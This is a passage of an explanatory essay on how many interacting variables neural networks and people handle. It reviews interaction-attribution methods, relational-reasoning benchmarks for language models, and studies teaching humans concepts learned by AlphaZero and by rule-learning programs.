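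The interactions of all the visible groups always sum to the original score. This is a fact of arithmetic that would hold even if the scores were random, so it doesn't support the claim, common among researchers in this field, that this "universal matching" guarantees the method is faithful to the network. For ten words, the method replaces 1,024 scores with 1,024 interactions, which is informative only if most of the interactions are close to zero.

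### AND, OR and Fourier terms

The formula produces AND terms, each of which counts only when every word in its group is visible. An OR term counts when at least one word in its group is visible. If any one of three words is enough, an exact description takes seven AND terms but only one OR term. Kang and colleagues use a third kind, Fourier terms, which are parities like the rule for the hallway light. The sign of each Fourier term depends on whether the number of visible words in its group is even or odd.

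The same rule can look very different in AND terms and Fourier terms:

| Rule for three words | AND terms | Fourier terms, apart from a constant |
|---|---|---|
| All three needed | Triple 1 | Every single word, pair and triple, each of size 1/8 |
| Any two suffice | Each pair 1, triple −2 | Every single word and the triple, each of size 1/4 |
| An odd number visible | Each single word 1, each pair −2, triple 4 | Triple only, of size 1/2 |

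The highest order is three in every case, but the strength is distributed differently across the orders. For the rule that any two words suffice, the AND expansion has pair terms but no single-word terms, while the Fourier expansion has single-word terms but no pair terms. This affects the results because researchers usually discard small terms. If a rule requires all ten of its words, it has one AND term with a coefficient of 1, but 1,024 Fourier terms with coefficients of about 0.001, which a search for large terms would miss.

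AND terms have a different weakness: they can magnify small errors in the scores. An AND term for ten words combines 1,024 scores. If each score had an independent error of about 0.01, the error in the term would be about 0.32. Fourier terms do not have this problem, so Kang and colleagues calculate them first and then convert them to AND terms.

### The interactions in one prompt

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared about fifteen open language models on 20 prompts from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. In each prompt, they chose ten meaningful words to hide. They described each model's scores with a mixture of AND and OR terms, chosen to minimize their total size. In one prompt, the words "strong" and "spatial" together added 0.87 to the score for "variation" as the next word. In another, either "fly" or "airspace" lowered the score for "rules"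 by 0.53.

Ten words have about 2,000 possible interaction terms, but a prompt typically has only 50 to 150 notable ones. Lou and colleagues then compared models in pairs, counting an interaction as shared if it involved the same words and pushed the score in the same direction in both models. Each prediction had 2 to 22 shared interactions and 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared interactions were stronger, involved fewer words and mostly raised the score, while the positive and negative effects of the unshared ones largely cancelled out. By the study's measure, shared interactions accounted for 61–77% of the score in the more recent models and less in older ones.

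Lou and colleagues suggest that the unshared interactions are mostly noise, but cancellation alone does not show this. The rule that any two of three words suffice contains no noise, yet its pairs contribute 3 and its triple −2, so only a fifth of their total magnitude remains after cancellation.

Studies of how interactions change provide better evidence. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open models the same multiple-choice questions with trivial differences in format, such as "ANSWERS" in place of "Answers". One question asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. The change barely affected the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" (0.62 to 0.61), but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Even when a model's answer stayed the same, most of its notable interactions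 reversed direction or changed in size by more than a factor of two. Interactions among many words were the least stable. Larger models were more stable overall, mainly because their interactions among few words were more stable.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked interactions while models received extra training on a particular task. Within roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions that involved many words and cancelled each other out, and kept a small number that involved few words. With further training, new interactions among many words appeared, and the gap between performance on the training examples and on new ones widened. This suggests that many of the new interactions reflect quirks of the training examples.

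These results are consistent with each other, but they come from overlapping groups of researchers who use the same method. Some of the instability may also arise because AND terms magnify errors. Interactions among several words are not always noise, since a person would also combine "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" to answer the question.

### The context around a pair

Another line of research uses "order" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with the number of inputs that interact. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, always measure the interaction between two inputs, and define the order as the number of other inputs that are visible at the time. They call this a multi-order interaction. For a pair i and j and a set S of other visible inputs, they calculate:

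v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

They then average this over all sets S of the same size, *m*.

An interaction can have a high order in this sense without involving many variables. In the team of 100 people, Ann and Ben's pair score adds the same amount whether they are alone or with the 98 others, so their multi-order interaction is equally strong at every order from 0 to 98.

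Deng and colleagues measured multi-order interactions in networks that classify images, three-dimensional shapes, short texts and tables of data. In all of them, interactions were strong when almost all of the rest of the input was hidden or almost all of it was visible, and weak when about half was visible. They call this pattern the interaction bottleneck. It appeared by about the tenth pass through the training data and persisted to the end of training.

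Their proposed proof starts from the number of different contexts of each size. With 12 inputs, a pair has ten others around it, so there is one context of size 0, one of size 10, and 252 of size 5. Training adjusts the network a little at a time, and Deng and colleagues assume that the adjustments that different contexts call for average out to zero. The average of 252 such adjustments is then much smaller than a single one, by a factor of about √252, or 16. The full formula makes the strength of learning proportional to

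(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

where n is the number of inputs and C(n − 2, m) is the number of contexts of size m. For 12 inputs, learning with half the context visible is about 3% as strong as with none visible, and learning with the full context is 9% as strong.

Deng and colleagues report that they checked the assumption of a zero average in experiments. However, for 100 inputs, their formula makes learning at middle orders less than a trillionth as strong as with no context, far too weak to match real networks. They get a good match by replacing the number of inputs with a much smaller effective number, arguing that networks learn redundant features. The proof therefore explains the shape of the curve better than its depth.

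At least part of the dip also has a simpler explanation. The measurement averages over all contexts of the same size, so effects that vary irregularly between contexts cancel most at the middle sizes, where there are the most contexts. A table listing an output for every setting of 12 switches, filled in by coin tosses with no learning involved, would give interactions about 16 times weaker in the middle than at either end.

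Deng and colleagues shifted the order of networks' interactions by adding terms to the training objective that encouraged or discouraged particular orders. Networks that favoured small contexts did better on new data and were harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs. Those that favoured large contexts fitted the training data better.

### Finding interactions in long texts

Hiding every combination of words is possible for ten words but not for a whole page, because each added word doubles the number of model runs. A 100-word text has about 75 million groups of five words. Kang and colleagues' SPEX algorithm handles around 1,000 inputs by assuming that nearly all Fourier terms are close to zero.

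The algorithm hides words in chosen patterns so that each large term leaves its own sequence of plus and minus signs in the scores. It decodes these sequences with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. It then subtracts the terms it has found and looks for more. This takes about 20,000 runs for 100 words and about 43,000 for 1,000 words or more.

Kang and colleagues report that the terms usually involve fewer than five inputs, partly because they set up the code to recover groups of up to about five. One test of how much the method may have missed is how well its terms predict the network's output when other words are hidden. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, the terms explained essentially all of the variation. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, about 80 terms explained 71%, while the summed effects of single words explained 59%. For questions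 about long passages, the terms explained only about half to two-thirds. The rest could come from larger groups or from many small effects.

Some of the interactions are easy to understand. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a modified trolley problem, in which a person can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley that is already heading away from the people on the track. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly chose "false" 92% of the time. Using SPEX, they found a harmful four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". They suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

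In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did the same with about a tenth as many runs, and tested their method on texts of up to 512 words. They run the network on versions of the text with random parts hidden, then train a set of small decision trees to predict the network's scores. They extract the interactions from the trees, which are quick to analyse. Around 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

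The method relies on the fact that large interactions tend to contain smaller ones. Butler and colleagues took the largest terms for film reviews and captioned images and removed one input at a time from each group. More than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest terms. In simulations where large groups did not contain smaller interactions, the trees did badly.

### The staircase argument

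This pattern matches a theory about how networks learn. Butler and colleagues cite work by Emmanuel Abbe and others on "staircase" functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous one by a new input. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each randomly 1 or −1, and the network has to learn which ones matter. The first input affects the output by itself, so the network can detect it easily. It then only has to learn which of the other 99 inputs combines with the first, and after that which of the remaining 98 combines with those two. That makes at most 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 possibilities.

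If the output is only x₁x₂x₃, no single input or pair helps predict it, and there are 161,700 possible triples. The staircase plays the same role as the clicks in Simon's safe. According to this argument, networks learn interactions among many inputs mainly by building on interactions among fewer, so a large interaction with no smaller parts should be rare.

The evidence from ProxySPEX is consistent with this but does not establish it. A rule that requires five particular words has a single AND term, but its Fourier representation has a term for every subset of those words, all of equal size. The hierarchy Butler and colleagues found could therefore come partly from their use of Fourier terms. It still has some bearing on learning, since each of the five words gives a small clue by itself. That clue becomes half as strong with each word added to the rule, so rules that require many words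 at once are hard to learn from random examples.

The staircase argument is compatible with the interaction bottleneck because the two lines of research define order differently. Networks can reach high orders through lower ones in the first sense and still be strong at high orders and weak in the middle in the second. Order in the staircase argument is the number of inputs in a term, while in the bottleneck research it is the number of other inputs visible when a pair's interaction is measured. In the staircase function above, let each input be 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The first two inputs then have an interaction of 1 when the third is hidden and 2 when it is visible. With 97 irrelevant inputs added, Deng and colleagues would record an interaction of 2 at order 98, although no term involves more than three inputs. A network trained on complete examples is also trained on each pair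 in its full context from the start, so it does not need to learn the interaction in half-hidden contexts first.

### From words to concepts

The graph experiment put the human limit at an interaction order of three, or four at most. In the language models studied so far, the interactions that are stable and shared between models mostly fall within or near that range. This is evidence against the premise that large models routinely use concepts people can't grasp even with the workarounds, at least if such concepts are supposed to involve large groups of words that have an effect only in combination. However, these methods can miss large groups, which weakens the evidence.

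One reason is that researchers who choose ten words leave the rest of the prompt visible. If three of the chosen words interact with five words in the background, the method records an interaction of order three. Hiding words also produces text unlike anything people write, so some of the measured interactions may show only how a network reacts to strange input. Most of the models were small. The largest open one had 72 billion parameters, and the only closed one was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Lou and colleagues note that their results may not extend to frontier models.

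Even a perfect measurement would count words, not the concepts a person has to relate. Zhang and colleagues found an interaction between "laws", "of" and "motion" that made a model more likely to continue with "acceleration". The interaction has order three, but for anyone who has studied physics the phrase is one chunk. The count also depends on the input unit. In one test with 128 sentences, SPEX correctly found that three of them had to be combined to answer a question. That interaction has order three over sentences but probably a much higher order over words.

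Hiding words can also miss interactions, because a single word can bring several concepts into play and a network may combine these in ways that hiding words cannot separate. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for interactions between learned features. It extends a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a network's activity as a sum of a few features, by adding terms for pairs and triples of features. A "star" feature and a "coffee" feature can then combine to represent Starbucks, whereas a plain sum cannot distinguish Starbucks from a text that mentions both stars and coffee. The added terms made concepts easier to identify in four small language models, but the extended autoencoder reproduced the models' activity only about as accurately as a plain sum did. Because it has no terms beyond triples, the study cannot show whether features interact in larger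 groups.

The number of interactions may be a bigger obstacle than their order. A person could examine 100 interactions from one prompt one at a time and understand most of them. But each prompt has its own set, and these studies do not show how many different interactions a model uses across all prompts. If the sets follow a few general patterns, a person could learn those. Otherwise, the model is more like the manager's 4,950 pair scores, which are simple individually but have no overall summary.

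## How many related variables language models can handle

The ceiling argument rests on the assumption that large models can work with more related variables than people can. Models have a clear advantage in that the whole prompt stays available to them, so they don't have to hold its contents in a small working memory. But they make mistakes when they have to relate several new things at once, and researchers have begun to measure how quickly those mistakes increase with the number of things.

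### Number puzzles

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (Fesser, Ektefaie et al., 2026) introduces puzzles in algebra, biology and chemistry built around Halford's measure, relational complexity. The puzzles vary relational complexity separately from size, so the missing number can depend on one other number in one grid and on many in another grid of the same size.

The algebra puzzles resemble Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which one cell of a grid is missing. In the easiest, every row repeats a single number, so a row that begins 761, 761 must end in 761. A harder rule makes the last number in each row the sum of the others, each with a plus or minus sign that depends on its column:

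| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 723 | 38 | 761 |
| 152 | 204 | 356 |
| 233 | 279 | ? |

Two columns can have only four combinations of signs. Plus signs for both columns fit both complete rows, so the answer is 512. REL gives this puzzle a complexity of three. In the nine-by-nine version, eight columns can have 256 combinations of signs, and the complexity is nine.

The models had eight answers to choose from, so guessing would score 12.5%. The project's web page, *Exploring relational reasoning capabilities in LLMs with REL*, gives these averages over grids of different sizes:

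| Rule | Complexity in REL | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each row repeats one number | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Each number adds a fixed amount to the one before | 2 | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| Each row has the same numbers in a different order | Length of the row | 80% | 59% | 54% |
| The last number is a sum with plus and minus signs | Length of the row | 28% | 24% | 17% |

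The first two rules stayed easy even on 30-by-30 grids, but Gemini and Claude could only guess at the reordering rule on grids that size. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the number of things a model must bind limits it more than the amount of input does.

Their ratings for the harder rules are doubtful, though. Once a solver knows the signs, it can add one number at a time to a running total, as in the calculation of distance in five dimensions. Finding the signs takes more work, but only requires solving eight equations, one for each complete row. For the reordering rule, a solver can go through a complete row and tick off the numbers that also appear in the unfinished one. So by Halford's measure, neither puzzle becomes more complex as the grid grows. Fesser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to one of their chemistry tasks, giving a comparison of up to 50 molecules a complexity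 of two because a model can compare them one at a time.

Some of their results also suggest a difficulty other than relational complexity. With five-digit numbers, GPT solved 91% of the nine-by-nine reordering puzzles but only 25% of the three-by-three sums, although the sums are much simpler by REL's measure. When Claude failed at reordering, it often went back and forth between possible rules until it reached its text limit. Once it settled on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude nearly always found the missing number.

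### Species and mutations

In one of the biology tasks, the model receives the DNA sequences of a group of species, usually 50, and their family tree. It has to list the distantly related species that share a stretch of DNA. Average accuracy was 15% when there were two such species, 35% when there were four, 13% when there were ten and 1% when there were 25. An answer counted only if the whole list was right, which could by itself explain the decline from four species to 25. A model that found each species with a probability of 77% would list all four 35% of the time, all ten 7% and all 25 about 0.1%.

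Another task is similar to the graph experiment on people. The model is given measurements of how well a protein works under every combination of several mutations, and chooses the verbal explanation that fits. In one example, the protein scores 2.40 without mutations, 1.75 with the first, 1.25 with the second and 0.57 with both. Separately, the mutations lower the score by 0.65 and 1.15, so the score with both should be 0.60 if neither affects the other. The actual score is only 0.03 lower, so the intended answer is that they act independently.

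GPT-5.2's average accuracy on three sets of protein measurements was as follows:

| Mutations | GPT-5.2 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 33% |
| 3 | 32% | 25% |
| 4 | 45% | 25% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 6 | 9% | 25% |

People in the graph experiment could handle three-way interactions but did no better than chance with five factors, so on this evidence GPT-5.2 was no better than people and perhaps worse. However, the model's below-chance scores mean that it tended to choose wrong explanations, perhaps as much because of their wording as because of complexity. An interaction counts only if it exceeds 12% of the range of scores, a cutoff the example prompt does not mention.

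Nobody has tested people on the same tables. *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks* (John, 2026), an article from the researchers' institute, describes some REL tasks as "relatively simple for humans", but the study it covers tested no human participants. Most people could solve the three-by-three sum above, but few would finish a 30-by-30 grid, even with paper.

REL also provides little evidence about newer models. The three in the table are about a year old, and stronger ones have appeared since. Fesser and colleagues tried one later model, GPT-5.4, on two chemistry tasks. In one, it had to find the missing members of a set of molecules that share a formula, and it could use chemistry software. It found only 9% of them, fewer than the older models, although a larger share of its suggestions were correct. As of June 2026, the project's page listed no later models.

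Such limits can change quickly. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested models on the sentences "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." To say what Bob prepares, a model has to connect both people to the same word. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other large models struggled, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do it.

### Chains of personal relations

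In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) told five models who among six people was whose friend, enemy, parent or child, then asked questions such as who Amber's parent's friend was. In half the questions, the model had to write a formula, such as friend(parent(amber)), instead of naming the person. They define complexity as the number of relations in the question plus one. Average accuracy fell from 93.0% at complexity 3 to 88.2% at 4, 86.0% at 5 and 82.4% at 6.

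This kind of complexity is the length of a chain of lookups. A solver can look up Amber's parent and then that person's friend, and each lookup relates only three variables: the starting person, the relation and the person it leads to. A model that made a mistake in 3.6% of lookups would correctly answer 93% of questions with two lookups and 83% of those with five, which is close to what Evelo and colleagues found. The drop in accuracy on longer chains therefore doesn't suggest that any single lookup became harder.

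The 32 people in the study's final analysis answered 77% correctly at complexity 3, the only level they attempted. They were better at naming the person (83%) than at writing the formula (71%), while the models were better at formulas. The models did better overall, but people might have improved with more time and practice.

### Signs of arity inside models

Kobrosly (2026), in *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers*, gave Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters artificial prompts containing relations with three to six arguments, and looked for arity (the number of arguments) in the models' internal activity.

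Kobrosly reduced each word's activity in a layer to as many coordinates as there were words in the group under study. Two words then become two arrows on a plane, and the turn from the first to the second is either clockwise or anticlockwise. For the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 3), the calculation 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 gives 5, and the positive sign means the turn is anticlockwise. Swapping the words gives −5. This calculation is a determinant, which also gives a sign for larger groups. For three words, the sign shows whether their arrangement in space is left-handed or right-handed.

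Kobrosly took 20 groups of words from each prompt and measured how consistent their signs were, using entropy. Entropy is 0 if all the signs agree and 1 if they split evenly. As a control, Kobrosly scrambled the groups by taking each argument from a different relation in the same prompt while keeping it in its role. The strength of the signature is the entropy of the scrambled groups minus that of the real ones. If 18 of 20 real groups had the same sign and the scrambled ones split evenly, it would be 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. The results were:

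| Arguments in the relation | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

In every case the signature was strongest when the group had as many words as the relation had arguments. These figures come from the best layer for each case, which could exaggerate them, but Kobrosly got similar values by choosing the layer with half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. When the wording varied, the signature was still strongest at the matching size in all eight tests of the largest model and seven of the eight tests of each other model.

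The match between group size and arity may come partly from how Kobrosly formed the groups. A full-size group always contains the same roles in the same order, but smaller groups mix different combinations of roles. A relation with six arguments, for example, has 20 possible triples. If each combination had its own typical sign, mixing them would make the smaller groups look inconsistent, even if the model never combined all six arguments. Halford and colleagues would also call the complexity of a single fact indeterminate, no matter how many things it involves.

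The signature is also a poor predictor of ability. It was strongest in the smallest model at every arity, yet that model did no better than guessing at choosing which of four descriptions matched a grid of YES and NO marks. In the larger models, Kobrosly could switch the answer on this task by changing the activity at the marks. But each mark links only a row and a column, so this experiment did not test relations with three to six arguments.

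### Holding many links at once

Language models are better than people at keeping track of many simple links. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), they can draw on far more of the earlier words in a text than people can. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, compared 48 people with models on short stories in which characters move objects around. On open questions about where an object ended up, people's accuracy fell from 87.2% with one stationary object to 65.0% with three moving ones. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect even with four objects. People had 40 seconds to read each story and then answered from memory, while the models still had access to the text. Each object is in only one place at a time, so the task tests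 how many object-location pairs a reader can track, not how complex a relation they can process.

A model that keeps the text may still use it incorrectly. In the N-back task, people see a series of letters and decide whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) tested 15 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and all did worse as N rose, as people do. At N = 2, they typically accepted 79% of letters that matched the letter one or three places earlier instead of two, but only 4% of other wrong letters. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could distinguish these near misses from true matches almost perfectly. Weakening the traces of the other letters improved performance in 42 of 43 cases, but sharpening the models' attention made little difference. The models had the information,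 but other letters interfered when they used it. This resembles Oberauer's finding that people remember which words were on a list but confuse their positions.

### New relations and learned ones

All these tests present new relations in the prompt, but models also use relations they learned in training. Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019), in *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, trained two networks on simple stories, such as visits to restaurants. Expensive restaurants were always far away, so a network could learn to supply the distance when a story left it out. In one version of the training, Lois and Albert never went to a restaurant. The networks were then given stories in which Lois and Albert did go, and were asked who had done what. This test and two similar ones kept the structure of the stories but changed which people or things usually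 filled each role. Each network fell below chance on at least one of the tests. The networks had learned the patterns in their training stories but could not reliably put a different person into a familiar role.

Current models are much better at this, but the distinction still matters for the ceiling argument. The top-quark network learned the relations among its inputs in training, not from a prompt. Halford's limit on people also excludes learned associations. A model could therefore fail at a puzzle with nine new numbers and still use a relation among dozens of variables that it learned in training.

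REL, the personal-relation task and the arity signatures do not measure stored relations. The closest evidence is the interaction order over words, which was mostly low in the models studied so far. A more direct test would train a model on a relation of six or more variables that the reduction test cannot split, then check whether the model can apply it without writing intermediate steps.

### Reasoning in writing

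Models can also work in stages by writing out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This is a form of segmentation, because the model can reuse each written result as a single item. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 could follow a long series of changes when they wrote down the intermediate states, while smaller or older models lost track after a certain number of changes. On the personal-relation task, the ordinary version of Qwen 2.5 fell from 92.2% at complexity 3 to 76.9% at complexity 6, while the version trained to reason at length fell only from 91.9% to 89.1%.

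According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a model that writes out its reasoning can in theory compute far more than it can in one pass through the network. But writing helps only if the model can name each intermediate result and find it again. Counting a long row of identical items is difficult because a model that has written "37" still needs some way to tell which item was the 37th.

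Written steps helped only a little in REL. Fesser and colleagues told models to solve the DNA task in four stages, which raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with four species but left it at 5% with 25 species. On two of the algebra puzzles, raising the limit on reasoning from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) added only two or three percentage points. The researchers conclude that the models cannot maintain enough bindings at once. However, the stages still required the model to scan about 50,000 letters of DNA by itself, and the researchers did not report letting it write a program to do this.

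Written reasoning is easier to follow than the network's internal activity because a person can check it one step at a time. But each step comes from relations stored in the network, and the text may not show them. For example, a model might write that a review sounds sarcastic and reason correctly from there, without stating which combination of words made it sound that way.

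## Teaching people what machines have learned in chess, rules and proofs

The most direct way to find out whether people can grasp what a machine has learned is to try to teach it to them. Researchers have done this with chess strategies and short logical rules. Since autumn 2026, mathematicians have also had long AI-written proofs to study.

### Finding new ideas in a chess program

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself, plays better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

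AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues assume that each concept has its own direction in the network's activity. To find that direction, they compare the continuation that the search selected from a position with others that it rejected. They look for a direction along which the activity is higher at every move of the selected continuation than at the same move of the rejected ones.

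Suppose the activity had only three numbers, which after the first move were (3, 1, 2) in the preferred continuation and (1, 1, 4) in a rejected one. The direction (1, 0, 0) picks out the first number and passes because that number is higher in the preferred continuation. The direction (0, 0, 1) fails because the third number is lower there. The real activity has thousands of numbers and many directions pass, so the researchers choose the one whose entries have the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. They also look for directions that are lower in the preferred continuation, because a good plan may be to avoid something.

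Researchers looked for ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training by using positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They searched two layers of the network in which AlphaZero's games took up more independent directions than grandmasters' games (8,269 versus 7,857 in one layer). The difference suggests that AlphaZero's play contains something that human play lacks. But the number of directions doesn't measure how many variables a concept relates, so it doesn't show that any of the new concepts relates more variables than a person can consider at once.

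Many directions found this way represent ideas that people already know, or work only in a single position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. As the student, they picked the latest version that chose the same move as the full program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students learned much faster from such positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

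The second filter tested novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, however many main directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions, so fewer than one in 50 of the original candidates survived both filters.

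### Four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions. Each attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
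|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The evidence that the players learned the concepts is weaker than the totals suggest. Each player saw different concepts, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, and that the players may just have started looking for more surprising moves. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. But eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to a net 11 puzzles must have a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less than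 three standard errors above zero. It is probably not due to chance, but the study is best read as a demonstration that such teaching can work.

One puzzle illustrates a concept the players had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the position around Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better but would lose the game if the pawn had not advanced.

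The value of the sacrifice thus depends on the position of one pawn, which anyone who knows the game can understand once someone points it out. Human players miss it because they learn early not to give up a queen for less valuable pieces. More generally, Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero does not.

In a second puzzle for the same concept, White follows a different plan and sacrifices a pawn near its own king. The grandmaster could explain this plan well, listing what each move protected, prevented or prepared. But Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what the two plans have in common, and they doubt that their own description fully captures it. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four. The player grasped the individual plans by the standard of explicit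 reasoning, but we cannot tell from the scores whether the player also grasped the idea that connects them, because a person can find the right moves through tacit skill.

### What the teachability filter leaves out

The filter limits what the study can show about which concepts are beyond people. The grandmasters never saw concepts that an earlier AlphaZero could not learn from examples, and people might have failed to learn some of those too. But the 97.6% discarded is not an estimate of how many concepts people cannot learn, because those candidates probably included known ideas and patterns that occurred by chance in a single position. People may also be unable to learn a concept that passed the filter, since the student was a network of the same design as the teacher. Five of the 13 concepts brought no improvement, although with four puzzles each this could easily be chance.

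The search also covered only concepts that a single direction with few large entries can represent. Schut and colleagues note that it could miss concepts that the network encodes in more complicated ways, and plans that depend on several concepts. The study therefore shows that people can learn some machine concepts that are new to them, but not whether they can learn all of them.

There may be many more such concepts to look for. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. The deeper layers, which are responsible for its stronger play, do so with only 50–65% accuracy. Lomasov and colleagues call these deeper representations "alien". The low accuracy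 shows that familiar concepts describe them badly, but that would also be true of a new concept that people could learn quickly.

### Rules that help and rules that harm

Some programs state what they have learned as explicit rules, so nobody has to extract it from a network, but the rules can still be hard to follow. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues recount in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) that early programs learned to classify chess endgames with decision trees, which are branching series of questions about a position, and that chess experts had difficulty understanding the trees. The designers of another early chess program limited each definition to 7 ± 2 clauses, a range they took from Miller's work on memory.

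Ai and colleagues wanted to know when such rules help people. Their standard came from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who reserved the term "ultra-strong machine learning" for programs that can teach people what they have learned, so that the people measurably improve at the task. Their own program learned to win at noughts and crosses. It used the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Its rules amount to the following:

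1. To win in one move, complete a line.
2. To win in two moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
3. To win in three moves, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair. After the opponent blocks it, you must be able to use the second rule.

Many adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and three trials with the ordinary game found no consistent effect of explanations. The researchers therefore disguised it as the Island Game, in which players win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. All participants learned what a pair was and saw the correct moves for some practice positions. Half also received explanations based on the rules, in words and pictures.

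The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group, whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. The explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins. They helped with two-move wins, a difference that chance would produce about 3% of the time. With three-move wins, people who received explanations did worse than people who had only seen the correct moves, a difference that chance would produce about 0.5% of the time. A smaller group of students showed no clear effects.

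The researchers also asked participants to describe their strategies. None of the 86 descriptions of three-move wins met the study's criteria for a good description, although participants had chosen the right move in about half to three-quarters of the cases. Some may have had a skill they could not put into words, and others may have guessed.

Ai and colleagues explain the results by a "cognitive window" that an explanation must fit. Its first limit is on how much the learner has to search through to acquire the rule. They imagine a learner trying out possible rules built from a few templates and basic concepts. With the four templates and two basic concepts in this game, the number of possibilities is 32ⁿ for a rule with *n* clauses:

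| Clauses | Possible rules |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | About 1 million |
| 7 | About 34 billion |

They estimate that the online participants could learn rules with two clauses and the students could learn rules with four. The three-move rule has seven clauses. The second limit is that applying a rule must take less effort than working out the move without it. The one-move rule fails this condition because applying it means checking whether a move completes a line, which is all anyone would do without the rule.

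Both limits, two and four clauses, are tentative. The researchers estimated them from the same participants whose results the limits are meant to explain. They also measured effort by counting symbols, which Halford and colleagues considered a poor guide to how hard a step is.

The harmful explanation does not show that people cannot grasp the strategy. The three-move rule describes a game that many people master, and it splits into steps: threaten, wait for the block, then make two threats at once. Participants failed to learn it from one explanation in a session of about an hour. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching the smaller goals first and building up, but did not test this.

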